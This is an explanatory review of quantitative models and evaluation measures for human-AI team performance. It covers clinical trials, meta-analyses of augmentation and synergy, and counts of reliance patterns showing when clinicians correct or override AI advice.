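# Quantitative models of human-AI team performance and how to evaluate them

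## Human-AI teams and the need for models that predict their performance

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems whose combined work produces one result, such as a diagnosis, a piece of software or a stock order. Researchers in human factors, statistics, economics and computer science study how good that result is and what it depends on. Some build quantitative models that predict a team's performance from measurements of the person, the AI and the way they work together. Such models are needed because studies have repeatedly found that a skilled person working with a good AI often does worse than one would expect from their separate records.

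In an April 2026 trial, for example, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues gave 101 American generalist physicians cases based on questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025, since revised). The physicians each wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with a chat window to the language model GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. A grading program compared the plans with lists of actions that specialists had rated for benefit and harm. Plans scored well if they included what the patient needed and left out harmful actions, and severe errors counted most.

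Physicians with GPT-5.4 scored higher than physicians without AI but lower than leading AI systems working alone. The chat transcripts showed part of the reason, which is that physicians left many appropriate actions suggested by GPT-5.4 out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4 as they had used it. This is a theoretical upper limit, since no physician worked that way. Still, it means the physicians and the AI each contributed things the other missed, and the final plans left some of them out.

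The same pattern appeared with earlier models. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. The median score was 74% with conventional resources and 76% with GPT-4 added, while GPT-4 alone reached 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that poor prompting and attachment to first impressions may have been causes, but the trial measured neither.

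The standalone performance of a human and an AI does not determine how well they perform together. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), radiologists alone reached a balanced accuracy of 0.698, and the AI model alone reached 0.824. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on each type of case, which keeps common types from dominating the score. Radiologists supported by the model reached 0.743, and the model supported by radiologists reached 0.841. The last score is too close to the model's own to be good evidence of a gain over the model alone. But the two joint scores differ by almost ten percentage points, even though both arrangements combined the same kinds of expert and model, with the roles reversed.

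Separate scores for the human and the AI don't show whether they fail on the same cases or what happens when they disagree. Improving the AI can even make the team worse. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a user study in which this happened. Teams can also do better than expected. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from both a language model and a conventional optimisation algorithm scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, a person with the algorithm or the language model with the algorithm.

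### Three arrangements

Models of human-AI teams start from an assumption about who does what. Three arrangements cover most of them.

In some human-AI teams, the AI advises and the person decides. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the program 84% of the time when it flagged an embolism and 97% of the time when it predicted none. They rejected 30% of the flags at first, but only 12% by the second year. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so the fall could reflect well-earned trust or growing complacency. Either way, a model fitted to the first months would have predicted too many rejections in the second year.

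In another arrangement, the AI acts and the person supervises. Human-factors researchers have studied this since the 1970s as supervisory control, in which the person sets the goals, watches whether the system is behaving normally, and steps in when it is not. A current example is an engineer reviewing a coding agent's changes to a program. Wu and colleagues expect medicine to adopt this arrangement too, with clinicians auditing AI systems rather than reading every output, because clinicians don't have enough attention to check everything.

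A person and an AI can also divide the work, each handling some of the cases or steps. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a small maze game in which a language model and a person each steer a figure towards the same target. Only one figure moves per turn, and the model chooses whose turn it is. Two of the strongest models, GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B, always took the first move when their route was shorter or the routes were equal. When the person's route was shorter, they gave the person the first move in 82.5% of games. Command R, a weak model that solved only 22% of mazes alone, was not selective in this way. Four of the researchers played the human part, so the percentages are weak evidence about people in general. The design still shows that judging how often an AI involves a person requires knowing who was better placed to act.

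Real workplaces mix these arrangements, and other classifications exist. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, also lists AI systems that limit what the person can do. The three-way split is useful here because each arrangement requires a different prediction: whether the person will take the advice, whether the supervisor will notice a fault, or whether the right party will get the task.

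### Whether to call it a team

The definition at the start of this section is loose. Stricter definitions require interdependent roles, shared understanding of the situation and mutual trust. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) found little consistency in practice. When screening the literature, Hughes and Habli excluded 111 of 252 papers because they used the phrase only for the performance of some system with people and AI in it, and gave no further information about the setup. The 53 experimental papers they kept fell into five types of team. In one study, a person and an AI checked faces at the entrance to a building. In another, two people and an AI flew photographic reconnaissance. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings carry over from one type to another, and the same doubt applies to any model fitted to only one type.

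The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" for machines. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Human-Centered AI*, he argues that future technologies are more likely to be "supertools and active appliances, rather than teammates". He writes that people must be able to anticipate what a system will do because they, not the machines, are responsible for the outcome. According to Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, he also worries that the metaphor encourages engineers to imitate human abilities when they could be exploiting what computers do differently.

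The National Academies committee granted that these arguments have merit but kept the word. It distinguished teammates from tools by their function. A soldier depends on a helmet and a map, but these are tools because neither has a role that adjusts to the soldier's. An AI system that takes on a role and works interdependently with people can meet the definition of a team member, as a search dog does. The committee denied that this makes the AI human-like or equal in authority, and it held that a teammate can remain fully under human control. It also conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being good teammates, and it valued the word partly as a standard to build towards.

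Whether people call an AI a "teammate" or a "tool" matters little for predicting performance unless the label changes how they behave. A formula for the accuracy of a radiologist with an AI gives the same result under either name. But people may follow a "teammate" more readily than a "tool", as Shneiderman's warning about misled users suggests. If so, the label affects an input to the models, and experimenters can measure the size of the effect.

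### A few statistical terms

*Accuracy* is the share of cases that a person or an AI gets right, and the *error rate* is the share they get wrong. An AI that is right on 90 of 100 scans has an accuracy of 90% and an error rate of 10%. Differences between percentages are in *percentage points*, so a rise from 74% to 76% is two points.

A *probability* is a number from 0 (never) to 1 (always), and for repeated events it can be read as a long-run frequency. Much of the work on teams uses conditional probabilities, which are calculated within a subset of cases. For example, the probability that a doctor is wrong may be 0.1 over all patients but much higher among patients on whom the AI is wrong.

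*Correlation* measures how closely two things vary together. Suppose a doctor and an AI each misread 10 scans out of 100. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect them to share about one mistake, and the correlation between their errors would be 0. It would be 1 if they misread exactly the same ten scans, and slightly negative if they never misread the same scan. If they shared five mistakes, it would be about 0.44. The doctor would then be wrong on half of the scans that the AI gets wrong, making her a much weaker safeguard than one would expect from her 90% accuracy.

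Experiments use samples, so their results come with a *confidence interval*, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the estimated benefit of GPT-4 was 2 points, with a 95% interval from -4 to 8. This rules out a large benefit but doesn't show that the benefit was zero.

### What a quantitative model does

A quantitative model of a team has three parts. The inputs are facts one can measure beforehand, such as each party's accuracy. The parameters are numbers that describe how the team works. The modeller estimates them from data, or the designer chooses them. The outcome is a testable prediction of, for example, the team's accuracy, completion time or rate of serious errors.

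Divided work gives about the simplest example. Let *w* be the share of cases that go to the AI, *a* the AI's accuracy on those cases, and *h* the person's accuracy on the rest. Then

team accuracy = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *h*

In a hypothetical team, the AI is right on 90% of all cases, the person is right on 80%, and the AI handles 70% of the work. If cases are assigned at random, the team's accuracy is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.87, which is worse than the AI alone. If someone can instead sort the cases so that the AI is right on 96% of its share and the person on 90% of theirs, the team's accuracy rises to 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.942. The overall scores of 90% and 80% still hold if each party would be right on only about 76% of the other's share. The same standalone scores can therefore produce a team accuracy of 87% or 94%, and the model shows that predicting which requires measuring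 each party's accuracy on its own share. When no simple formula exists, researchers write a program that simulates many cases with an artificial person and an artificial AI and counts the results.

Models of team performance can help a hospital forecast how well its doctors will do with a new AI system before buying it. The models are also useful after the purchase. Once a team is at work, nobody sees how the person or the AI would have done alone on the same tasks, and finding out means paying to repeat them (Khosravi and Huo, 2026). In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo fit a predictor to a small pilot that tested the person, the AI and the team, use it to estimate the missing results, and correct it with a limited number of repeats. In all six clinical settings they reanalysed, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone.

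Models also help people choose a team design. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians made diagnoses with an AI that combined its opinion with theirs. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% with the usual tools and 90% for the AI alone. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares ordinary advice with a stricter procedure, in which person and AI judge separately and a second person settles any disagreement. The stricter procedure did better by 8 points for weak decision-makers and by 1.9 points for strong ones, though it also uses more human labour. There are far more possible designs than anyone will pay to test, and a model can narrow the choice. To do so, it only has to rank the designs correctly, even if all its predictions are a few points too high.

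Supporting a safety claim is much harder. Suppose a severe error gets past both the AI and the person once in 10,000 cases. A trial the size of Wu and colleagues', with 606 written plans, would have about a 6% chance of containing even one. A model can estimate the rate of this rare event from the rates of more common ones, such as the AI making a severe error and the person then missing it. The estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that the person will be as alert when a severe error occurs in real use as they were in the test.

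### From lists of factors to predictions

Much of the literature on human-AI teams offers descriptive frameworks, which name the factors that matter but do not predict performance. The National Academies report cites one from NASA with three principles: two-way communication about goals, openness about what the automation is doing and why, and operator control over who does which task. A designer can use these principles as a checklist, but not to determine whether explanations are worth including if they slow the operator by two seconds per decision.

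After reviewing the field, the committee's central complaint about modelling was that "none of these efforts has progressed toward computational models" or had measured how much each factor matters. This was expert opinion rather than a systematic count, and it concerned models of teams. The committee knew of older quantitative work on people and automation and recommended building on it. In *Human-AI Teaming*, a review of the report, Quandt went further, arguing that if good individual performance does not guarantee good team performance, the first thing one needs is a mathematical model of the team.

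Under the report's Research Objective 2-4, the missing models should give numerical predictions for different team compositions, processes and designs, both in routine operation and in failure. They should cover unexpected events outside the AI's training data and account for trust, the operator's awareness of the situation, and biases in both the person and the AI. Performance during failures is harder to predict because data on them are scarcest.

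The committee's "none" was no longer true by 2026. Some models are based on signal detection theory, which treats each judge as reading a noisy signal. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) uses this theory to derive limits on when a team can beat its members, and checks them on 4,000 pairings of people and AI models that had labelled the same images. *Lens of Calibration* uses how well each party's stated confidence matches its actual success rate to work out when to merge two predictions and when to hand the case to a single party. Other models describe how people weigh advice, how well supervisors monitor a system that rarely fails, and how errors build up over a long task. But labelling images is a routine task with a known answer, so success there leaves the second half of Objective 2-4 largely untested.

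## What counts as good performance by a team

To judge a team, one needs a *loss*, a number that rises as the work gets worse. In a classification task it can simply be the error rate. Let *H* be the person's loss when working alone, *A* the AI's loss alone and *T* the team's loss, all on the same cases. Then

augmentation means *T* < *H*

synergy means *T* < min(*H*, *A*)

where min(*H*, *A*) is the smaller of the two standalone losses. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity by the synergy inequality and measure the size of the gain as min(*H*, *A*) − *T*. A team with synergy always has augmentation too, but many teams have augmentation without synergy.

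Whether a team counts as performing well can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Cabrera and colleagues ran an experiment with several tasks, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for each. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, so the team did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%, so the team did better than either alone.

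The bird team beat both of its members, so it had synergy. The review team beat the person by 14 points but lost to the AI by 4. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by only 9 points for birds, so a researcher who only compared people with and without the AI would call the review team the greater success. They would have to test the AI alone to see that it was more accurate on reviews without the person.

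The right baseline depends on which alternatives are available. If the law or safety rules forbid full automation, the relevant test is augmentation. If an organisation already runs the AI without people, it will want to know whether adding a person makes performance worse (*T* < *A*). If a person alone, the AI alone and the team are all options, the test is synergy.

"Alone" also needs defining, because in the inventory experiment described earlier, the person "alone" already had recommendations from a conventional algorithm. A pair may also do better simply because it has two members. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) checks this by pairing two different language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1. That pairing brought only marginal gains, which suggests that the benefit of mixing people with AI in that task came from larger differences in how people and AI search.

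Comparing a team with the better of two measured scores also biases the result against the team. Suppose the person and the AI are each right 80% of the time, and each score has a typical measurement error of 3 points. The higher of the two scores will average about 81.7%, so a team that is also right 80% of the time will appear to fall short by 1.7 points. The bias is small when either the person or the AI is clearly better, but it matters when they are close.

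### What the experiments found

The main attempt to pool this evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combines results from many studies. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the team. These experiments gave 370 effect sizes, each comparing one team with its baseline.

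The experiments used different units, such as accuracy, error and ratings of quality. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted each comparison into Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (team's mean score − baseline's mean score) / *s*

Here *s* is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their means. *J* is a correction factor slightly below 1 that removes an upward bias in small samples. A positive *g* means the team did better. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

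The average *g* was -0.23 for synergy (95% confidence interval -0.39 to -0.07) and 0.64 for augmentation (0.53 to 0.74). On the test just imagined, the average team would score about 6 points above the person alone and about 2 points below the better of the person and the AI working alone. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation among the synergy results, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular team's synergy.

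The kind of task was one of two factors that explained some of the variation. Synergy averaged -0.27 when people chose among fixed options and 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The difference was statistically significant, although the interval for creation tasks included zero and only 34 effect sizes came from such tasks.

The other factor was whether the person or the AI did better alone. Synergy averaged 0.46 when the person was stronger and -0.54 when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but part of the pattern follows from the definitions. When the person is stronger, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison, so any improvement on the person counts as synergy. When the AI is stronger, an improvement on the person counts as synergy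 only if it exceeds the AI's lead. Teams improved more on the person's solo performance when the AI was stronger (0.74), but they still did worse than the AI alone.

The published version, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, adds a reason to suspect that the augmentation figure is too high. Experiments with less precise estimates tended to report larger augmentation, as would happen if disappointing results often went unpublished. The synergy results did not show this pattern.

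Most of the AI systems in these experiments were older, non-generative ones. In October 2026 the same researchers published a follow-up covering only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). AI agents found and screened the papers, then extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 420 of them, almost none of which were in the earlier review. The average effect size was 0.53 for augmentation and -0.35 for synergy (interval -0.52 to -0.18).

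The pattern held after the technology changed, but the synergy estimate rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, those from experiments that also ran the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments moves the estimate to -0.20, so its sign is better established than its size. The agents may also have made mistakes, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, though a second AI model audited another 30 and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The review will also tend to lag behind the newest models because the agents accepted only peer-reviewed papers.

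*AutoAnalysis* also found more synergy where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This comparison between studies was exploratory, and experiments with divided work may differ from the others in many ways. Augmentation was greater in experiments where the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect of explanations.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason why explanations helped so little in the older studies. It re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and records whether participants found out the right answer after each case. Most participants did not. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Synergy averaged -0.31 where people received explanations without feedback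 and 0.30 where they received both, though the interval for the latter ran from -0.18 to 0.48.

People may be unable to learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them when it was wrong. The evidence for this is limited, because only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random. It is safer to conclude that a team's average performance over a beginner's first 30 cases may be a poor guide to its performance after a year of work.

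Individual studies with language models have mixed results, partly because they use different baselines. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) tested two models from 2024 and report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. They call these gains synergy, but both figures compare people with and without AI, so they show augmentation in the terms used here.

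*AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT helps researchers with a much harder task, reproducing published results in social science. The study randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which worked without AI, used ChatGPT as an assistant, or let it lead with minimal oversight. The assisted teams beat the AI-led teams but not the teams without AI, so the study did not find even augmentation.

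A study can also be too small to be conclusive. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared physicians who used an AI with the AI alone. The odds of success were 1.24 times as high for the physicians, but the 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so they could have been considerably worse than the AI or considerably better.

Synergy is easier to find when the person and the AI judge separately and a formula combines their answers. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a 2025 study in which such combinations gave the most accurate diagnoses, because people and AI models made different mistakes. This suggests that synergy is often possible, and that teams lose it when people decide how to use the AI's output.

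### Does anyone do better, or only the average?

A team can show synergy on average even if no individual worker does. Suppose an AI scores 70, while half of the workers score 60 alone and half score 90, for an average of 75. If the weaker workers copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, half will score 70 and half 90. The average with AI is then 80, which beats both 75 and 70, but no worker has scored higher than both the AI and their own score alone.

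*AI Agents for Inventory Control* separates these two effects. In a classroom experiment, 69 people played a game in which they ordered stock for three products. In the team condition, players saw the algorithm's and the language model's recommendations, with the model's reasons, before choosing an order. The score was profit as a share of the revenue from meeting all demand with no stock left over. Higher is better here, so the population-level measure is

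average team score − the higher of (average human score, AI score)

The teams averaged 0.534 and the better alternative averaged 0.484, so the 10% advantage mentioned earlier is a population-level gain of about 0.05. Teams did worse when the language model placed the orders and players could only send it guidance every four periods. They averaged 0.464, slightly below the 0.482 that the model and algorithm achieved without a person.

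At the individual level, the measure for each player is

player's score with AI − the higher of (same player's score without AI, AI score)

Individual synergy can't be observed directly, because each player managed a given product either with the language model or without it. Its average is easy to estimate by comparing the players who had the model with those who did not. The estimates for the three products were 0.048, -0.012 and 0.022, and only the 0.048 was clearly different from zero. They average about 0.02, which is less than half of the population-level gain. The remaining 0.03 is about what one would get if every player matched the better of their own score and the AI's.

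Some people can gain and others lose even when the average gain is near zero. The experiment's analysis therefore includes a lower bound on the share who gain. For example, if the better of a person's own score and the AI's would be 0.5 or less for 80% of people, but only 40% score 0.5 or less with the AI's help, then at least 40% must have gained by moving above 0.5. The bound is the largest difference between these two percentages over all possible scores. It does not depend on the shape of the distributions or on matching individuals across groups.

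The estimated bounds were 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9% for the three products. These results are encouraging but weaker evidence than they appear, because there were only about 20 players for each combination of product and condition. With groups that small, a gap of ten points or more will often appear by chance even if the AI has no effect. The reported confidence intervals all exclude zero, but this is less reassuring than usual because the estimated bound can never be negative. The 60.5% estimate is the most convincing because that product's average gain was also clearly positive.

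### Hard cases for the definitions

Some tasks are impossible for either party alone. For example, a person who can't program and an AI with no access to the office's machines might still fix a broken script together. Both standalone losses are then at their maximum, so any success by the team counts as synergy. This is correct but uninformative, because it doesn't distinguish a team that succeeds once in a hundred attempts from one that succeeds every time. The 2024 meta-analysis had to exclude such tasks because it needed a standalone score for each party. For these tasks, the useful measure is the team's success rate compared with what the job requires.

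Unequal errors cause more trouble, because they can reverse a verdict. Imagine 1,000 scans read by a person, an AI and a team, with these results:

| | Missed cancers | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts as 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 10 | 90 | 100 | 290 |
| AI alone | 30 | 50 | 80 | 650 |
| Team | 20 | 40 | 60 | 440 |

The team has synergy when measured by total errors, but when errors are weighted by their harm, it does worse than the person alone and so lacks even augmentation. The verdict changes when a missed cancer counts as worse than five false alarms. More data about the team can't settle which verdict is right, because that depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

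*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* notes that a person can be worth including even when an AI is cheaper and more accurate on average, because the person can prevent rare but very costly errors. It recommends including the expected cost of each kind of error in the measure of performance. This seems right, provided that researchers decide how to weight the errors before they see the results. Otherwise they can choose weights that favour the human-AI team.

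A single weighted total can still hide a failure on the gravest cases, because if those cases are rare, many small gains elsewhere can outweigh a few extra disasters. Similarly, Ferrario and colleagues point out that a team can achieve synergy over a whole dataset while failing on a particular subgroup of people. One remedy is to add a condition, for example that the team must miss no more cancers than the better party does alone. The imaginary team above fails this condition because it misses 20 cancers, while the better party alone misses 10. A condition like this prevents minor successes from offsetting grave errors, which a weight does not. Testing it requires enough grave cases, and a study designed to measure average accuracy will often have too few.

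Time is another part of performance that accuracy leaves out. Ferrario and colleagues propose a net gain:

net gain = min(*H*, *A*) − *T* − *λc*

where *c* is the cost of working together, in minutes for instance, and *λ* is the improvement that an institution demands for each unit of cost. Suppose a team makes two fewer errors per 100 cases than the better party, but takes 300 minutes longer. If the institution wants at least one error avoided for every 100 extra minutes, the net gain is 2 − 3 = −1, and the team is not worth the trouble.

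The formula handles teams that gain accuracy by taking more time, but Ferrario and colleagues apply it only when the team already has synergy in accuracy. Many people use AI to get work of the same quality done sooner. If the loss counts only errors, a doctor who uses AI to write equally good reports in half the time shows no synergy and no augmentation. The loss has to include time from the start to capture this benefit. A loss that counts only time is no better, because an AI by itself will usually finish first, so a human-AI team could hardly ever show synergy. The pooled averages in *AutoAnalysis* mix measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality, which is another reason not to use them to predict any one of these.

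### Synergy as evidence of reliability

Ferrario and colleagues give a philosophical account of why synergy is useful. They start from the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that usually gives adequate results. They apply this view to someone outside the team, such as a patient deciding whether to accept a diagnosis that a doctor made with an AI. The patient can't check whether synergy occurred in their own case, because that would require knowing the right answer. But a record of past synergy is some evidence that this way of working is reliable.

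The evidence is *defeasible*, meaning that new information can overturn it. A software update might change the AI's errors, or a new doctor might use the AI differently. Ferrario and colleagues would therefore combine the record of synergy with other evidence, such as whether the task follows the standards of its field and whether the institution trains its staff and monitors mistakes.

They also argue that synergy is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If the AI never errs, no team can beat it, but a person who always follows it will be perfectly reliable. A poor doctor and a poor AI may do better together than either does alone and still be wrong most of the time. Both arguments are sound and follow directly from the inequality.

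The positive claim is less secure. Anyone who can show synergy must already have measured the team's own loss. If a patient knows that the team is right in 95% of similar cases, it's hard to see what they learn about their diagnosis from hearing that the doctor alone would be right in 90%. The comparison matters more to the hospital, which has to decide whether to keep both the doctor and the AI. Ferrario and colleagues could reply that synergy shows that the parties correct each other, and that a team that does this may cope better when one of them fails. That's possible, but one can measure the corrections directly by counting who was right before and after the advice.

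This approach also has no rule for weighing different kinds of evidence, so two careful assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same team. It is more useful as a checklist than as a way to predict performance.

Their advice to regulators not to make synergy a compliance target is easier to accept. Suppose a person and an AI at a hospital are each right 80% of the time alone and 88% of the time together. The hospital then buys an AI that is right 95% of the time, and the team's accuracy rises to 94%. The team no longer has synergy, because the new AI is more accurate alone, but patients are exposed to half as many errors as before.

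## Counting who corrects whom

A team gains when one party corrects the other's mistakes and loses when a wrong answer replaces a right one. An experimenter can count both by recording the person's first judgement, the AI's output and the final decision for each case. Each of the three is right or wrong, so there are eight possible *reliance patterns*. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write each pattern as three digits for the person, the AI and the final decision, in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

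The table gives the counts for two of the seven clinical studies in the analysis. In one, radiologists looked for abnormalities in knee MRI scans, and in the other, orthopaedists looked for fractures in spine X-rays. The doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one.

| Pattern | What happened | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Both wrong, final decision wrong | 82 | 4 |
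| 001 | Both wrong, final decision right | 1 | 10 |
| 010 | Only the AI right, final decision wrong | 238 | 9 |
| 011 | Only the AI right, final decision right | 46 | 38 |
| 100 | Only the person right, final decision wrong | 21 | 5 |
| 101 | Only the person right, final decision right | 202 | 45 |
| 110 | Both right, final decision wrong | 11 | 16 |
| 111 | Both right, final decision right | 947 | 161 |
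| Total | | 1,548 | 288 |

Campagner and colleagues also name the patterns, but the codes are less confusing. They call 011 "beneficial over-reliance", although the person in that pattern was right to follow the AI.

### When the team beats each member

Let each code stand for the number of cases with that pattern. The team is right in 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting one total from the other removes the patterns they share:

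team − AI = (001 + 101) − (010 + 110)

The person is right at first in 100, 101, 110 and 111, so in the same way

team − person = (001 + 011) − (100 + 110)

The team therefore beats the AI when 001 + 101 exceeds 010 + 110 and beats the person when 001 + 011 exceeds 100 + 110, and synergy requires it to beat both.

In the knee study, the radiologists' first judgements were right in 21 + 202 + 11 + 947 = 1,181 cases (76%). The AI was right in 238 + 46 + 11 + 947 = 1,242 (80%), and the final decisions were right in 1 + 46 + 202 + 947 = 1,196 (77%). The team was therefore right in 47 − 32 = 15 more cases than the radiologists alone, but in 249 − 203 = 46 fewer than the AI alone.

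Almost all the loss came from pattern 010. Radiologists changed to the right answer in only 46 of the 284 cases (16%) in which they were wrong and the AI was right. With everything else unchanged, 93 such changes would have been enough to beat the AI. Bad advice did much less harm, since radiologists kept the right answer in 202 of the 223 cases (91%) in which they were right and the AI was wrong.

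Two rates describe the same loss. The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects, here 203 of 306, or 66%. The *false override rate* is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the person changes to wrong ones, here 249 of 1,242, or 20%. The catch rate is much higher, but the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, so the radiologists introduced more errors than they corrected.

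The orthopaedists did far better than the radiologists. They were right in 227 of 288 cases (79%) when working alone, and the AI was right in 224 (78%). The team was right in 254 (88%), about 9 points more than the orthopaedists alone. The orthopaedists resisted wrong advice about as well as the radiologists, keeping their right answer in 45 of 50 cases. But when only the AI was right, they changed to the right answer in 38 of 47 cases (81%), about five times the radiologists' rate.

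### The two correction conditions

If a team always keeps an answer that the person and the AI share, patterns 001 and 110 never occur, and the two inequalities reduce to 101 > 010 and 011 > 100.

Campagner and colleagues call the first condition *Human Correction*, which means that when the final decision follows the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. The second is *Algorithmic Correction*, which means that when the final decision follows the AI against the person's first judgement, that judgement was wrong more often than right. If a team always keeps the answer when the person and the AI agree, it has synergy exactly when both conditions hold. If the AI is also more accurate than the person, only Human Correction needs to be checked, because a team that beats the AI must also beat the person.

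Real teams sometimes abandon answers that the person and the AI share. The two conditions still guarantee synergy if the team repairs at least as many shared errors (001) as the shared right answers it spoils (110). The spinal team failed this test, with 10 repaired and 16 spoiled, for a net loss of 6. It still had synergy because its correction margins, 45 to 9 for the person and 38 to 5 for the AI, outweighed that loss. The knee team met Algorithmic Correction, by 46 to 21, but failed Human Correction, by 202 to 238.

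Many researchers aim for *appropriate reliance*, in which people follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Campagner and colleagues express this as 011 > 010 and 101 > 100, meaning that people accept right advice more often than they reject it and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. Appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee synergy. Suppose only the AI is right in 100 cases, and the person accepts its answer in 60 of them. In another 40 cases only the person is right, and they keep their answer in 30. Reliance is appropriate in both groups, but the team is right in 90 of the 140 cases and the AI in 100. If the team also keeps every answer on which the person and the AI agree, it is less accurate overall than the AI alone.

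Synergy does not require appropriate reliance either. In one of the endoscopy studies below, clinicians rejected the AI's correct advice in 345 cases and accepted it in only 174. The team still had synergy because clinicians correctly overruled the AI in 494 cases, more than the 345 in which they wrongly rejected its advice.

### Seven clinical studies

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies. The table's last two columns give the share of correct first judgements that clinicians kept when the AI was wrong, and the share of wrong first judgements that they corrected when the AI was right. All percentages follow from the counts that Campagner and colleagues published.

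| Study | AI system | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Team minus the better | Right judgement kept | Wrong judgement corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | −3.0 | 91% | 16% |
| Electrocardiograms (ECGs) | simulated | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | −3.6 | 86% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | simulated | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | −5.6 | 85% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | simulated | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | −0.5 | 85% | 34% |
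| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | simulated | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | +1.6 | 78% | 34% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | real | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | +3.4 | 64% | 77% |
| Spinal X-ray | real | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | +9.4 | 90% | 81% |

All seven teams did better than the person alone. The AI was more accurate than the person only in the four teams without synergy, and all four failed Human Correction. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI makes people intervene less, so nobody corrects its errors.

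The counts don't support that explanation well. In the four supposedly trapped teams, clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their right judgements when the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 64% to 90% in the three teams with synergy. They were weaker at using good advice, correcting at most 41% of their own errors when the AI was right. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which first presented the knee and ECG studies, reports that the radiologists under-relied on the AI. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports a "substantial self-anchoring bias" in the knee study, meaning that radiologists stuck to their first answers. The failure of Human Correction adds little evidence of a trap, because when the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, it means almost the same thing as the team losing to the AI.

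A simpler explanation is that a more accurate AI is harder to beat, because it makes fewer errors for people to catch and gives more right answers for them to overrule. If the knee team caught 66% of the AI's errors and overruled 20% of its right answers whatever the AI's accuracy, the team would beat the AI only when the AI was right less than about 77% of the time.

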